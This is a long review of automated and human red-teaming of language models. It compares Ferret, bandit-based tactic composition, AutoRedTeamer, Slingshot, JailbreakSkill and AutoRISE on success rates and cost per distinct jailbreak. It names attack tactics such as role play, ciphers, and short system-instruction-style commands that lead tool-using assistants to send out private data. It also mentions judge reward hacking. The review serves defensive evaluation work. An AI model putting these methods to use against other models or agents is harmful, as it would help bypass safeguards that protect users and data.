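Rainbow Teaming tries one new prompt per iteration. Pala, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *FERRET*, have the mutator write several for the same destination cell. Llama Guard 2 discards those that do not fit the cell's risk category, and a scoring function ranks the rest. The best candidate replaces the cell's prompt if it scores higher. (A different framework, *FERRET* (2026), has the same name but builds multi-turn conversations.)

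Ferret picks a destination cell with probability proportional to exp((1 − z)/T), where z is the score of the cell's current prompt and T controls how strongly the program prefers low-scoring cells. If T is 0.5, a cell scoring 0.1 is about five times as likely to be picked as one scoring 0.9.

Pala and colleagues compared four ways of scoring candidate prompts. The first used Llama Guard 2's probability that a candidate is unsafe. The second used Mistral-7B, a small language model, to compare candidates in pairs. The third used Mistral-7B to remove the weaker candidates and Llama Guard 2 to choose among the rest. The fourth used a reward model that they trained themselves. To get its training data, they ran Rainbow Teaming with five candidates per iteration, ranked these together with the existing prompt, and split each ranking into pairs of neighbours. They then trained a model based on Llama-3-8B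 on 24,000 such pairs to pick the more harmful prompt.

The table shows the share of the grid's prompts that succeeded. Llama Guard 2 counts a reply as a success only if it is harmful in the cell's own risk category, while GPT-4 counts any unsafe reply. The Llama Guard 2 figures are the highest reached within 2,000 iterations, and the GPT-4 figures come from the same iteration.

| Method | Llama 2, by Llama Guard 2 | Llama 2, by GPT-4 | Llama 3, by Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3, by GPT-4 |
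|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49% | 92% | 60% | 90% |
| Rainbow Teaming with category filter | 89% | 81% | 92% | 80% |
| Ferret, Llama Guard 2 score | 100% | 78% | 100% | 76% |
| Ferret, Mistral as judge | 97% | 75% | 99% | 89% |
| Ferret, Mistral and Llama Guard 2 | 94% | 91% | 95% | 80% |
| Ferret, reward model | 95% | 95% | 94% | 89% |

Pala and colleagues report an improvement of 46 percentage points, from 49% to 95% in the first column. By GPT-4's count, the difference on Llama 2 is three points, and on Llama 3 plain Rainbow Teaming is one point ahead. The older search already found prompts that worked, but many of them did not produce the harm their cell was meant for, so its grid looks more varied than it is. The small mutator was probably a large part of the problem, since Samvelyan and colleagues used a mutator ten times the size and got 95% on the same target, as judged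 by the original Llama Guard.

The category filter alone, with no extra candidates, accounts for 40 of the 46 points. However, Llama Guard 2 is both the filter and the judge in these columns, which favours every method that uses the filter.

Reward hacking can also happen without any training. When Llama Guard 2 ranked the candidates, it later approved every prompt in the grid, but GPT-4 approved only about three-quarters. The gap was especially wide for specialised advice on Llama 3, where GPT-4 approved 20% of the prompts ranked by Llama Guard 2 and 80% of those ranked by the reward model. Pala and colleagues prefer the reward model because its results hold up best under both judges.

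Ferret saves the most time early in the search. With the reward model, it took 112 minutes to reach a 75% success rate, as judged by Llama Guard 2, while Rainbow Teaming with the category filter took 202. To reach 90%, Ferret took 299 minutes and Rainbow Teaming took 352, so the saving was only 15%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the saving shrank from 58% at a 65% success rate to 5.5% at 80%. Late in the search, most cells already hold a strong prompt, so having more candidates to choose from seems to help less.

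A tester who pays per query might not save money with Ferret. With five candidates, one iteration takes ten rewriting steps and up to five replies from the target, compared with two steps and one reply in Rainbow Teaming. Ferret must also filter and score the candidates. If Mistral is the judge, it compares them in pairs and repeats each comparison with the order reversed, because language models can favour whichever answer comes first. The reward model avoids these comparisons, but someone must first run the slower search to produce its 24,000 training pairs. The reported times appear to cover only the search that follows. Pala and colleagues also report that Ferret's prompts work on larger models than the ones it attacked.

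### Learning which ingredients to combine

A tester can also start from attacks that people have already tried. WildTeaming, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, uses a collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics from the internet. For each attack, the program picks a request and one or more tactics at random and puts them into an instruction for the attacker model. The size of the collection keeps the attacks varied, but the program doesn't use the results of earlier attacks to improve later ones.

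*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One, 2026) replaces the random choice with a bandit, a program that learns from experience which of many options work best. Even with one request and one tactic per instruction, there are about 672 million combinations, so the bandit has to estimate how well most of them would work without trying them. It compares the embeddings of requests and tactics, each shortened to ten numbers. When a combination works, the bandit raises its estimates for similar ones.

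In each trial, the program picks 500 combinations at random. A network with about 2,200 weights, far smaller than a language model, predicts a score μ for each one, with a variance σ² that measures the prediction's uncertainty. The program then draws a score for each combination from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and uses the combination with the highest drawn score. The attacker model writes the attack, the target replies, and the program uses Llama Guard 2's verdict to update the network. Once a combination has succeeded, the program does not use it again.

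Random draws give uncertain combinations a chance. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 for combination A, with a standard deviation σ of 0.05, and 0.3 for combination B, with a σ of 0.3. B gets the higher draw about a quarter of the time. If both values of σ were a tenth as large, B would almost never win, and the program would stay with what it knows. The variance is

σ² = λ · gᵀ U⁻¹ g

where g lists how strongly each weight of the network affects the prediction, and U is a matrix that grows with every trial. Combinations that resemble earlier ones therefore have a smaller variance. The tester sets λ, which scales the variance. Zymet and colleagues call the bandit "subtle" when λ is 1 and "aggressive" when it is 0.1 or 0.01.

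They compared both settings with random combination over 10,000 trials against each of three open models. Mixtral-8x7B wrote the attacks in every case. Each cell of the table gives the results for random combination, the subtle bandit and the aggressive bandit, in that order. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between successful attacks, so a higher number means less variety.

| Target | Success rate per attempt | Different requests that succeeded | Similarity |
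|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25%, 36%, 57% | 2,408, 3,021, 2,613 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.34 |
| Llama-3-70B | 9%, 16%, 45% | 864, 1,321, 1,052 | 0.26, 0.27, 0.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18%, 25%, 56% | 1,763, 2,240, 1,900 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.35 |

The methods had the same attacker, judge and number of attempts, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of what guidance by scores adds. The system more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate, as Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports, but only in the aggressive setting. The subtle bandit raised it by between a third and three-quarters.

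Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive bandit had about five times as many successes as random combination, but these covered only 22% more distinct requests because it used each successful request more than four times on average. The subtle bandit had about a third as many successes as the aggressive one, but its successes covered more requests and were hardly more alike than those from random combination. A developer who wants to know which subjects the target handles badly would learn more from the subtle bandit.

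The aggressive bandit did vary its tactics, using 2,933 different ones in its successes against Llama-3-70B, compared with 876 for random combination. Zymet and colleagues infer that the targets' defences depend more on the subject of a request than on the tactic. Giving the attacker three tactics at once also helped. An aggressive bandit then found 3,663 successful requests against Mistral-7B, though it had slightly fewer successes in total than with one tactic.

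The bandits' training carried over to other models. After training on Mistral-7B, the subtle bandit succeeded in 18% of attempts on Llama-3-70B without further training, compared with 16% for the one trained on Llama-3-70B itself. The 16% includes early trials, before that bandit had had much training, which may explain the difference. The aggressive bandit succeeded in 25% of attempts on Llama-3-70B when trained on Mistral-7B and 45% when trained on Llama-3-70B itself.

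On the HarmBench test set, Zymet and colleagues report success on 100% of goals against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. The best competing program, AutoDAN-Turbo, which invents and stores its own tactics, scored 97.6% and 67.2%. The bandit had already completed 10,000 trials against the same target using WildTeaming's requests. It then had up to 150 attempts at each goal, and one success was enough. If all goals were equally hard and attempts were independent, a success rate of 1.8% per attempt would produce the 93.4% result. Random combination succeeded in about 9% of attempts on Llama-3-70B, although with different requests and a different judge, so it might have done nearly as well with 150 attempts per goal. The HarmBench comparison does not include random combination, and it takes the figures for other methods from an earlier paper. The 10,000-trial experiment is much better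 evidence for the bandit.

### Choosing among whole methods

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to complete attack methods. It gives a language model a library of methods, including PAIR and several human-written jailbreaks, and lets it choose which one to try next on a request. The program records each method's success rate and cost, the combinations that worked, and similar past requests. A second agent reads recent papers on jailbreaks, writes code for promising methods, and tests them. If a new method succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent reworks it before adding it to the library.

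AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82% of 240 HarmBench requests against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 67% for AutoDAN-Turbo, 60% for both PAIR and TAP, and 18% for Rainbow Teaming. Against GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo did better, at 76% to AutoRedTeamer's 69%. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer reached 28% and the other searches 5% or less. But one fixed prompt by an expert jailbreaker reached 14% on that model, and AutoRedTeamer had that prompt in its library. Part of its advantage may come from starting with good attacks rather than choosing well among them. On Llama-3.1-70B, AutoRedTeamer's success rate was 75% with only the human-made methods and 78% with only the methods its agent had added.

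Zhou and colleagues also have the program write its own requests from the names of 314 risk categories, and say these are as varied as the human-written prompts in the AIR-Bench benchmark. They support this with a plot of embeddings of successful attacks in three broader categories. The points cover a similar area and spread more widely than PAIR's, but the plot doesn't provide a measure of variety that can be compared with other studies.

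### Searches against frontier models in 2026

These experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attacker was an open model without safety training, and it was not trained on the results.

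Franco used TAP, PAIR and two simpler attacks, persuasion and fixed templates. In the persuasion attack, the attacker rewrites the request once, for example as a hypothetical or with an appeal to authority, without seeing the target's reply. The fixed templates apply ciphers, split the text or add a standard role play. A scoring model guided the searches and flagged apparent successes. Five judge models from different companies then checked the flagged replies, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four judged the reply harmful.

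| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (part of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion, one prompt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The rates for TAP and PAIR are per goal, because Franco counts a whole search as one attempt. The rate for templates counts each of the six templates used for a request as a separate attempt. Even if each of the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 came from a different request, the templates would have succeeded on only about 1% of the requests.

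TAP beat persuasion on every model, but it also had more tries. Franco set it to a depth of three, with three variations of each prompt and four prompts kept per round, which in the original design allows up to 24 prompts per request. About half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came in the first round, before any score could have guided the attacker. Franco did not run a fair test of guidance, which would give persuasion the same number of prompts.

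The scoring model that steered the searches was often wrong. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes the scoring model flagged for PAIR against Opus 4.8, and 54.4% for TAP against the same model. Without the panel, PAIR's reported success rate would have been about 49% instead of 7.66%. PAIR stops when the scoring model flags a success, so false positives ended its search early on many requests, and it may have missed real jailbreaks.

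The rates also depend on how many judges must agree. For TAP and persuasion together, Opus 4.8's rate is 10.4% if one judge is enough, 5.8% if four must agree and 1.4% if all five must. One judge accepted only 20% of the flagged replies, while the others accepted between 58% and 67%. Fable 5 is the most resistant of the three models under every rule, but Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough. Franco read small samples of the confirmed replies and found no systematic overcounting, but nobody has checked them on a larger scale.

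Fable 5's rate under TAP was lower partly because it often returned nothing. It answered 56% of the TAP and persuasion attempts, while Opus 4.8 answered 91%. Among answered attempts, TAP succeeded on 9.7% against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Persuasion still succeeded less often against Fable 5 (0.7%) than against Opus 4.8 (3.1%). Fable 5.1 had the highest rate for both attacks (12.1% for TAP and 9.5% for persuasion), but Franco tested it months later with a different attacker model and, for TAP, a different scoring model. The newer attacker may have raised these figures.

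The models failed on different subjects. With TAP and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, where 26.7% of attempts succeeded, and on developing software exploits, at 21.9%. Attack success rates on these subjects were at or near zero for both Fable models. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5 on misinformation, at 21.7%. Successful attacks on one model would therefore be a poor guide to the next model's weaknesses, even when both come from the same developer.

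## What a successful attack costs

The average cost of one distinct success, meaning a successful attack that differs enough from earlier ones to count as new, is

F/N + c/(p · u) + h

F is the cost of setting up or training the attacker, and N is the number of distinct successes it then finds. c is the cost of one attempt, including compute for the attacker, the target and the judge. p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, u is the share of successes that are new, and h is the cost of human checking per distinct success.

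Suppose one attacker succeeds in 95% of its attempts, but only one in 50 of its successes is new. Then 1.9% of its attempts produce a new success, so it needs about 53 attempts for each one. A second attacker succeeds in 40% of its attempts, but one in four of its successes is new. It needs only ten attempts per new success, because 10% of its attempts produce one.

### What repetition does to the price

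Kwon and colleagues measured p and u in a comparison where each attacker made 1,024 attempts. The last column shows 1,024 divided by the number of distinct successes.

| Attacker | p | u | Attempts per distinct success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 0.3% | 341 |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 36.8% | 1.1% | 256 |
| GFlowNet, as in Lee and colleagues | 93.8% | 1.8% | 58 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 4.9% | 31 |
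| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 99% | 14 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 14% | 7.6 |

PPO and Stable-GFlowNet succeeded about equally often, but PPO needed 45 times as many attempts for each distinct success. Jailbreak-R1 failed more than 90% of the time but still needed far fewer attempts per distinct success than PPO.

Repetition also raises the formula's first term, the training cost per distinct success. If training costs $500 and each attempt costs $0.01, PPO's three distinct successes each cost $167 in training and $3.41 in attempts, while Stable-GFlowNet's 134 each cost $3.73 in training and $0.08 in attempts. A longer test would lower the training cost per distinct success only if the attacker kept finding new attacks.

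Finding a new weakness becomes harder as the test goes on. Suppose a target has 20 weaknesses and each success is equally likely to exploit any of them. The first success always reveals a new weakness, but once the tester has found 19, only one success in 20 reveals the last one on average. Finding all 20 takes about 72 successes on average, and the last weakness accounts for 20 of them. The average effort per weakness so far is therefore a poor guide to the effort needed to find the next one. Ferret's time savings also shrank late in the search.

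Human review can cost more than all the attempts. If a reviewer paid $60 an hour takes two minutes to read a reply, each reading costs $2. For the attacker with one new attack in every 50 successes, reading every success costs $100 per distinct success, while the 53 attempts cost $0.53. Software that groups similar attacks can reduce the work to one reading per group if it groups them correctly. False alarms add to the reading. In Franco's test of PAIR on Opus 4.8, the panel of judges confirmed 15.5% of the flagged successes, so a person doing the panel's work would have read six or seven replies for each real success.

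### When training pays for itself

Training an attacker takes time up front but makes each later success faster. GCG, a gradient search method from 2023, solves a new optimization problem for every request. AdvPrompter (Paulus et al., 2024) instead trains a language model to write the adversarial text. In a hypothetical case where a search takes ten minutes per request, and training takes ten hours but each request then takes five seconds, the trained model saves time overall from the 61st request onwards.

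Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, point out that AdvPrompter still needs the target's log probabilities, which show how likely the target was to produce each word. Their trained attacker, Slingshot, needs only the target's replies. The target is an assistant with tools for tasks such as email and banking. The attacker has no tools and has to persuade the assistant to take an action it would normally refuse, such as sending out private data. A program checks whether the assistant carried out the action, so measuring success requires no judge model.

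The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B and the target Qwen2.5-32B, both open models. Nellessen and Kachman made 100 attempts at each of 41 test tasks. Training raised the success rate per attempt from 1.7% to 67.0%. For tasks with at least one success in the 100 attempts, it also cut the expected number of attempts to the first success from 52.3 to 1.3.

Training took about 39 hours on four A100 processors, or 156 processor-hours, which costs about $500 at an assumed rental price of $3.20 per processor-hour. If an attempt costs $0.01, the trained attacker saves 51 attempts, or $0.51, on each success, and training pays for itself after about 980 successes. Given the confidence intervals for the two averages, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 770 to 1,340 successes.

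A tester would need at least 980 tasks to collect 980 first successes. The benchmark has 575, most of them variations on a smaller set of handwritten scenarios.

The choice of test tasks also favours training. Nellessen and Kachman first ran the untrained attacker 100 times on every task, then kept for the test only the tasks on which it had succeeded one to six times. On the 41 tasks they kept, these preliminary runs took 4,100 attempts, which would cost $41 at the assumed price. The untrained attacker had already succeeded on all 41, so a tester who wanted only one success per task could have stopped there.

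The average of 1.3 attempts covers only solved tasks, so it leaves out the attacker's failures. It would be higher if any solved task had taken dozens of attempts, so the trained attacker must have solved nearly all of them within ten. Its success rate within ten attempts was 80.4%, which suggests that it solved 33 of the 41 tasks and never solved the other eight. A tester who makes up to 100 attempts at each task before giving up would make 800 attempts on those eight and about 43 on the rest, or about 26 attempts per success. Giving up after ten attempts would reduce that to about four, but the tester does not know beforehand which tasks the attacker will never solve.

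Averaging only over solved tasks can make a weaker attacker look more efficient. Nellessen and Kachman also gave the untrained attacker a plain prompt with no advice on strategy. It succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, compared with 1.7% when the prompt told it to deceive the assistant if necessary. But it averaged fewer attempts on the tasks it solved, 41.5 instead of 52.3, probably because it solved only a few of the easier tasks.

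The price of training depends on whether the attacker runs the target model or pays for access to it. Slingshot made about 118,000 attempts over 460 training steps, with 256 attempts per step. The target ran on the same four processors, so the 156 hours include the time it took to reply. On a commercial model at $0.01 per attempt, the attempts alone would have cost nearly $1,200.

A tester can avoid that cost by training against an open model and then attacking a closed one. The table shows the success rates of this approach per attempt on the same 41 tasks.

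| Target | Untrained, plain prompt | Untrained, attack prompt | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (used in training) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not reported | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

On the last three models, Slingshot did worse than the untrained attacker, so its training would never pay for itself. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, Slingshot averaged 6.4 attempts on the tasks it solved, compared with 6.6 for the plain prompt. Slingshot solved more tasks within ten attempts, so its average may include harder ones. But if it saved only 0.2 attempts per success, a tester would need 250,000 successes to recover the $500 training cost.

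Slingshot's successful attacks also resemble one another. Nellessen and Kachman expected it to learn elaborate persuasion, but it converged on short commands written in the style of system instructions. If a developer counts these as a single weakness, finding it cost the full $500. Separate training runs found variants of the pattern, but each run adds to the cost.

Each attempt costs little because the attacks are short, at about 70 tokens. In a comparison of two training runs, allowing the attacker three messages instead of one raised its peak success rate only from 73.1% to 77.4%, so a single exchange works nearly as well. Without a penalty for gibberish in the reward, the attacker often filled its limit of 1,024 tokens with repetition, which costs more to generate and to read.

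F should also include failed training runs. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, some runs collapsed after the researchers added a diversity reward. If one run in three fails, each usable attacker costs 1.5 times as much as a single run.

### Counting calls to the target

Prices change, so many researchers count calls to the target instead. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on eight models, allowing up to ten calls per goal. It counted each failed goal as ten calls, which avoids the problem of counting only solved tasks.

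Their own method starts with a library of 16 ways to rewrite a request, such as role play, mixed languages and code completion, taken from published attacks. For each kind of risk, the program ranks the techniques by

average judge score + 0.45 · √(log N / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried the technique on that kind of risk and N is the total for all techniques. If N is 100, a technique tried five times gets a bonus of 0.43, and one tried 50 times gets 0.14. The program therefore favours techniques that have scored well but keeps trying those it knows little about. It trains no model.

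Each cell of the table gives averages over the eight models, first for AdvBench and then for HarmBench. The calls per success are the calls per goal divided by the share of goals reached. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and nests it in a scenario, such as code to complete.

| Method | Calls per goal | Goals reached | Calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.12, 7.28 | 32.7%, 39.7% | 24.8, 18.3 |
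| AutoDAN-Turbo | 8.11, 8.26 | 33.6%, 29.6% | 24.1, 27.9 |
| ReNeLLM | 5.84, 6.26 | 59.1%, 53.6% | 9.9, 11.7 |
| TAP | 5.60, 6.74 | 70.9%, 54.6% | 7.9, 12.3 |
| JailbreakSkill, random order | 5.98, 6.24 | 63.9%, 60.7% | 9.4, 10.3 |
| JailbreakSkill, ranked by score | 4.14, 4.63 | 72.0%, 68.1% | 5.8, 6.8 |

The last two rows use the same 16 techniques, so comparing them shows the effect of the judge's scores. Ranking reduced the calls per success by more than a third on AdvBench and by about a third on HarmBench. The bookkeeping it requires adds almost nothing to F.

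The number of calls per success varies much more between targets than between methods. On AdvBench, the ranked version needed fewer than two calls per success on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 66 on GPT-5.4. PAIR has a high average but needed only 29 on GPT-5.4, so a tester who chose between the two by their averages would have used more than twice as many calls on that model as with PAIR.

Wen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 study the failures and write new techniques, with up to 20 further calls for each unsolved goal. On GPT-5.4, the share of AdvBench goals reached rose from 13.9% to 62.5%. This added about 253 successes for at most 9,000 further calls, or no more than 36 calls per success, about half as many as each earlier success took. With the same limit of 30 calls per goal, PAIR reached 45.2% and TAP 28.5%. However, the call count excludes Claude Sonnet 4.5's work.

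Counting only calls to the target favours methods that do much of their work before contacting it. TAP's count, for example, excludes the prompts it discards. *SIR* (2026), which compares attacks on agents that operate a computer, gives a more extreme case. Its own method and an earlier one, MUZZLE, each had ten runs of the target agent per task, but MUZZLE first refined every attack in a series of trials on a language model alone. The equal number of runs therefore understates how much more work MUZZLE did. SIR still needed about half as many runs to reach a first success.

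The SIR comparison counts only the tasks that each method eventually solved. MUZZLE solved far fewer than SIR, mostly easy ones, so its average would probably be worse if it included the tasks that only SIR solved. Excluding unsolved tasks makes Slingshot look better, but here it probably understates SIR's advantage.

None of these counts measures variety of tactics. JailbreakSkill stops at the first success on each goal, and one technique may account for many of its successes. Together, the library's techniques succeed on more goals than any single one. When Wen and colleagues tried all 16 techniques once on every goal, at least one worked in 72.6% of cases, while the best technique for each model and benchmark worked in 54.0%. Trying them all took 16 calls per goal instead of one.

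### A search that trains nothing

Supporters of trained attackers often argue that they are cheap per attack once someone has trained them. AutoRISE, by Gautam and colleagues, offers a test of how much that matters, since it spent nothing on training and kept a record of its bill. A coding agent, Claude Code, edits a program that generates attacks. The program runs for five minutes, three judge models score the results, and the system keeps the edit if the total score improves. The score is

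0.60 · success rate + 0.10 · (diversity + novelty + category coverage + target coverage)

where each quantity lies between 0 and 1. Novelty is the share of attacks that differ enough from those of the last three rounds. Category coverage is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and target coverage is the share of targets with at least one.

Gautam and colleagues ran the search twice in 2026.

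| Targets | Rounds | Spending on model calls | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 3 | 36 | $41.07 | 579 | $0.07 |
| GPT-5.4, o4-mini | 150 | $74.78 | 258 | $0.29 |

The two runs cost $115.85 in total and took about 15.4 hours. Against the older models, successful attacks came steadily from the start and covered all eight harm categories within the first $5. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the initial techniques succeeded only 1–2% of the time, and the agent spent many rounds looking for better ones. The money spent on this early search is like a training cost, because the method it finds makes later successes cheaper.

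The price per success is a poor measure of what it costs to find distinct successes. In the second run, 97% of successes came from two techniques, a cipher for GPT-5.4 and a long series of harmless examples for o4-mini. If each technique counts as one discovery, each discovery cost about $37. The score may have encouraged this concentration, because a gain of ten percentage points in the success rate raises it as much as a gain of 60 points in diversity.

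Judging took between 54% and 72% of the money because all three judges read every attack and reply. A success requires two votes out of three, so a tester could save money without changing any verdict by using the third judge only when the first two disagree. A tester could also have one judge screen every reply and send only the apparent successes to the other two. If the first judge flags 5% of replies, this takes an average of 1.1 judgements per reply instead of three. But any success that the first judge misses is then lost, whereas in the present system the other two judges can outvote the first.

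A cheap judge can end up costing more if someone has to check many false successes. Gautam and colleagues tested judges on 1,100 replies that people had labelled. With an existing set of grading instructions, only 66.5% of the successes the judges reported were real, averaged over three datasets. New instructions raised this to 91.3%, but the share of real successes that the judges caught fell from 90.6% to 86.0%. The new instructions cost almost nothing per reply and removed most of the false successes.

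Gautam and colleagues claim that AutoRISE is "two orders of magnitude cheaper" than earlier methods, some of which needed hundreds to thousands of GPU-hours, but they did not run those methods for comparison. At $3.20 an hour, a method would need about 3,600 hours of training to cost a hundred times AutoRISE's $115.85, so the claim could hold for the most expensive methods. Slingshot's 156 hours, however, would cost about $500, only four times as much as AutoRISE. The paper also lists AutoDAN-Turbo both among the methods that need GPU-hours and among those that avoid training.

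Slingshot and AutoRISE had different goals, targets and definitions of success, so the ratio of their total bills doesn't show which attacker is cheaper per success. With AutoRISE, a tester can attack current models for about a hundred dollars without training anything. A trained attacker has to find enough new weaknesses to justify its higher starting cost.

Reusing old attacks is cheaper than either. Gautam and colleagues saved 200 successful prompts from each run and report that trying them on another model costs $1 to $3. The prompts found against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini succeeded 40.5% of the time on Kimi-K2.5 (about 81 times), at one to four cents per success. On GPT-5.2 they succeeded only 8.5% of the time (about 17 times), at no more than 18 cents per success. Developers can use this as an inexpensive first check on a new model, but it can find only weaknesses that other models share.

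### The price of a reliable attack

A recorded success may not work a second time. When Gautam and colleagues resent their saved prompts, about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. If the average price of $0.29 applies to both models, a success that can be repeated once costs about $1.00 on GPT-5.4 and $0.67 on o4-mini, excluding the cost of the repeat.

When a program keeps every prompt that worked once, some will inevitably fail when tried again. Suppose it tries 1,000 prompts and each has a 5% chance of success. It keeps about 50 that succeeded by luck, and only two or three of those will work on the next attempt. Gautam and colleagues attribute the low repeat rate to randomness in the targets' replies. The overall success rate of the 200 prompts varied by less than two percentage points between repetitions, so the set is more useful as a test than any single prompt in it.

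The developer may want to fix a weakness even if it appears in only one reply in ten. Reliability matters more for estimating how much an attacker would have to spend, since an attacker may want an attack that works on every request.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* reports the cost of attacks of that kind. It calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the goals in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cybercrime. The testers assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known techniques. Of these, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each.

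Dividing the cost by the number of candidates tried gives a rough price for testing one candidate. One candidate in 16 was universal against Grok 4.5 and one in 56 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so testing each candidate cost about $4 for Grok and $5 for Gemini. These estimates ignore the leaderboard's correction for redundant candidates, which corresponds to u in the formula. Even so, testing a candidate costs hundreds of times more than the $0.01 assumed for a single attempt, because the testers have to try it on many goals and judge each reply.

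Testing on fewer goals would be cheaper but less reliable. An attack with a true success rate of 50% has about a 1 in 18 chance of passing the 75% threshold with 10 goals, where it needs at least eight successes. With 50 goals, its chance of passing is about 1 in 6,500.

A tester can save money by testing in two stages. Trying 1,000 candidate attacks on five goals each takes 5,000 attempts, and trying the best 100 on 50 more goals takes another 5,000. Testing every candidate on 50 goals would take 50,000. But the two-stage method misses any reliable attack that happens to do badly on its first five goals.

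When no attack succeeds, the formula gives no finite price. The leaderboard's testers found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they report only lower bounds. If 1,000 independent candidates all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such candidates would succeed, so finding a successful one takes more than 330 candidates on average. At $4 a candidate, that is at least $1,300. These techniques may also never find a universal attack, however much the tester spends.

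### The operator's time

People still have to set up the programs, start them and read the results. One recurring task is turning a newly published attack into code that runs on the tester's own system. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used language models to do this. One model plans the program from the paper, another writes it, and a third checks it line by line against the plan. This took an average of 28.2 minutes per attack. Converting thirty attacks one after another would take about 14 hours of machine time.

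A faulty reimplementation could make a good attack look expensive, so Fang and colleagues compared each program's success rate with the published one. The average difference was 0.26 percentage points because differences above and below the published rates nearly cancelled out. Ignoring direction, the programs were off by an average of 5.7 points, with the largest differences 16 points below and 20 above. The models could consult the original code for 22 of the 30 attacks but had only the paper for the other eight.

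The low set-up cost makes it practical to try many known methods before paying to train a new one. But known attacks become less effective as developers patch against them. The *AI Security Leaderboard* adapted most of the techniques it borrowed because patching was expected to make exact copies of public prompts work less well.

Agents can also run the attacks. The security company Dreadnode used its 2026 agent to carry out 674 attacks in about three hours, or one every 16 seconds. Paying an operator $60 an hour to watch the whole run would add about $0.27 to the cost of each attack. Reading the replies would take much longer than the run, more than 22 hours for one person spending two minutes on each.

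## Comparisons with human red teamers

Developers relied on people to attack their models before automated methods worked well, and the results depended heavily on who took part. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, and some succeeded far more often than others.

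Two years later, people still beat the automated attacks then in use. Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had skilled testers attack protected models over several messages. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench goals, against defences where the reported success rates of automated attacks were in single digits. But those automated attacks sent only one message, so part of the difference may come from the longer conversations rather than from human skill.

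### What human testing costs now

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people compete to break AI models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company's October 2026 contest on indirect prompt injection offers $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are paying for the prizes.

A similar contest in late 2025 offered $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt and $4.63 per success. AutoRISE, the automated search described earlier, spent between 7 and 29 cents on model calls per success, though on different targets and goals.

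Prizes are only part of the cost, because contestants do most of the work unpaid. The $40,000 in prizes comes to $86 per contestant. If each contestant had worked for ten hours at $60 an hour, the labour would have cost $278,400, or about $32 per success. The organisers also had to build the scenarios and run the models.

The price per distinct success is higher still, because Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their counts but kept near-copies. Among the 2,679 successes they selected for further tests, 63 followed almost the same template, and all 63 came from one person.

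Capable testers may also be getting harder to find. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models, because testing agents takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

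### Typing and scripting on Crucible

Dreadnode runs Crucible, a website where anyone can practise attacks on protected language models, for example by getting one to reveal a secret string. Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users could type into a chat window or send prompts from a program.

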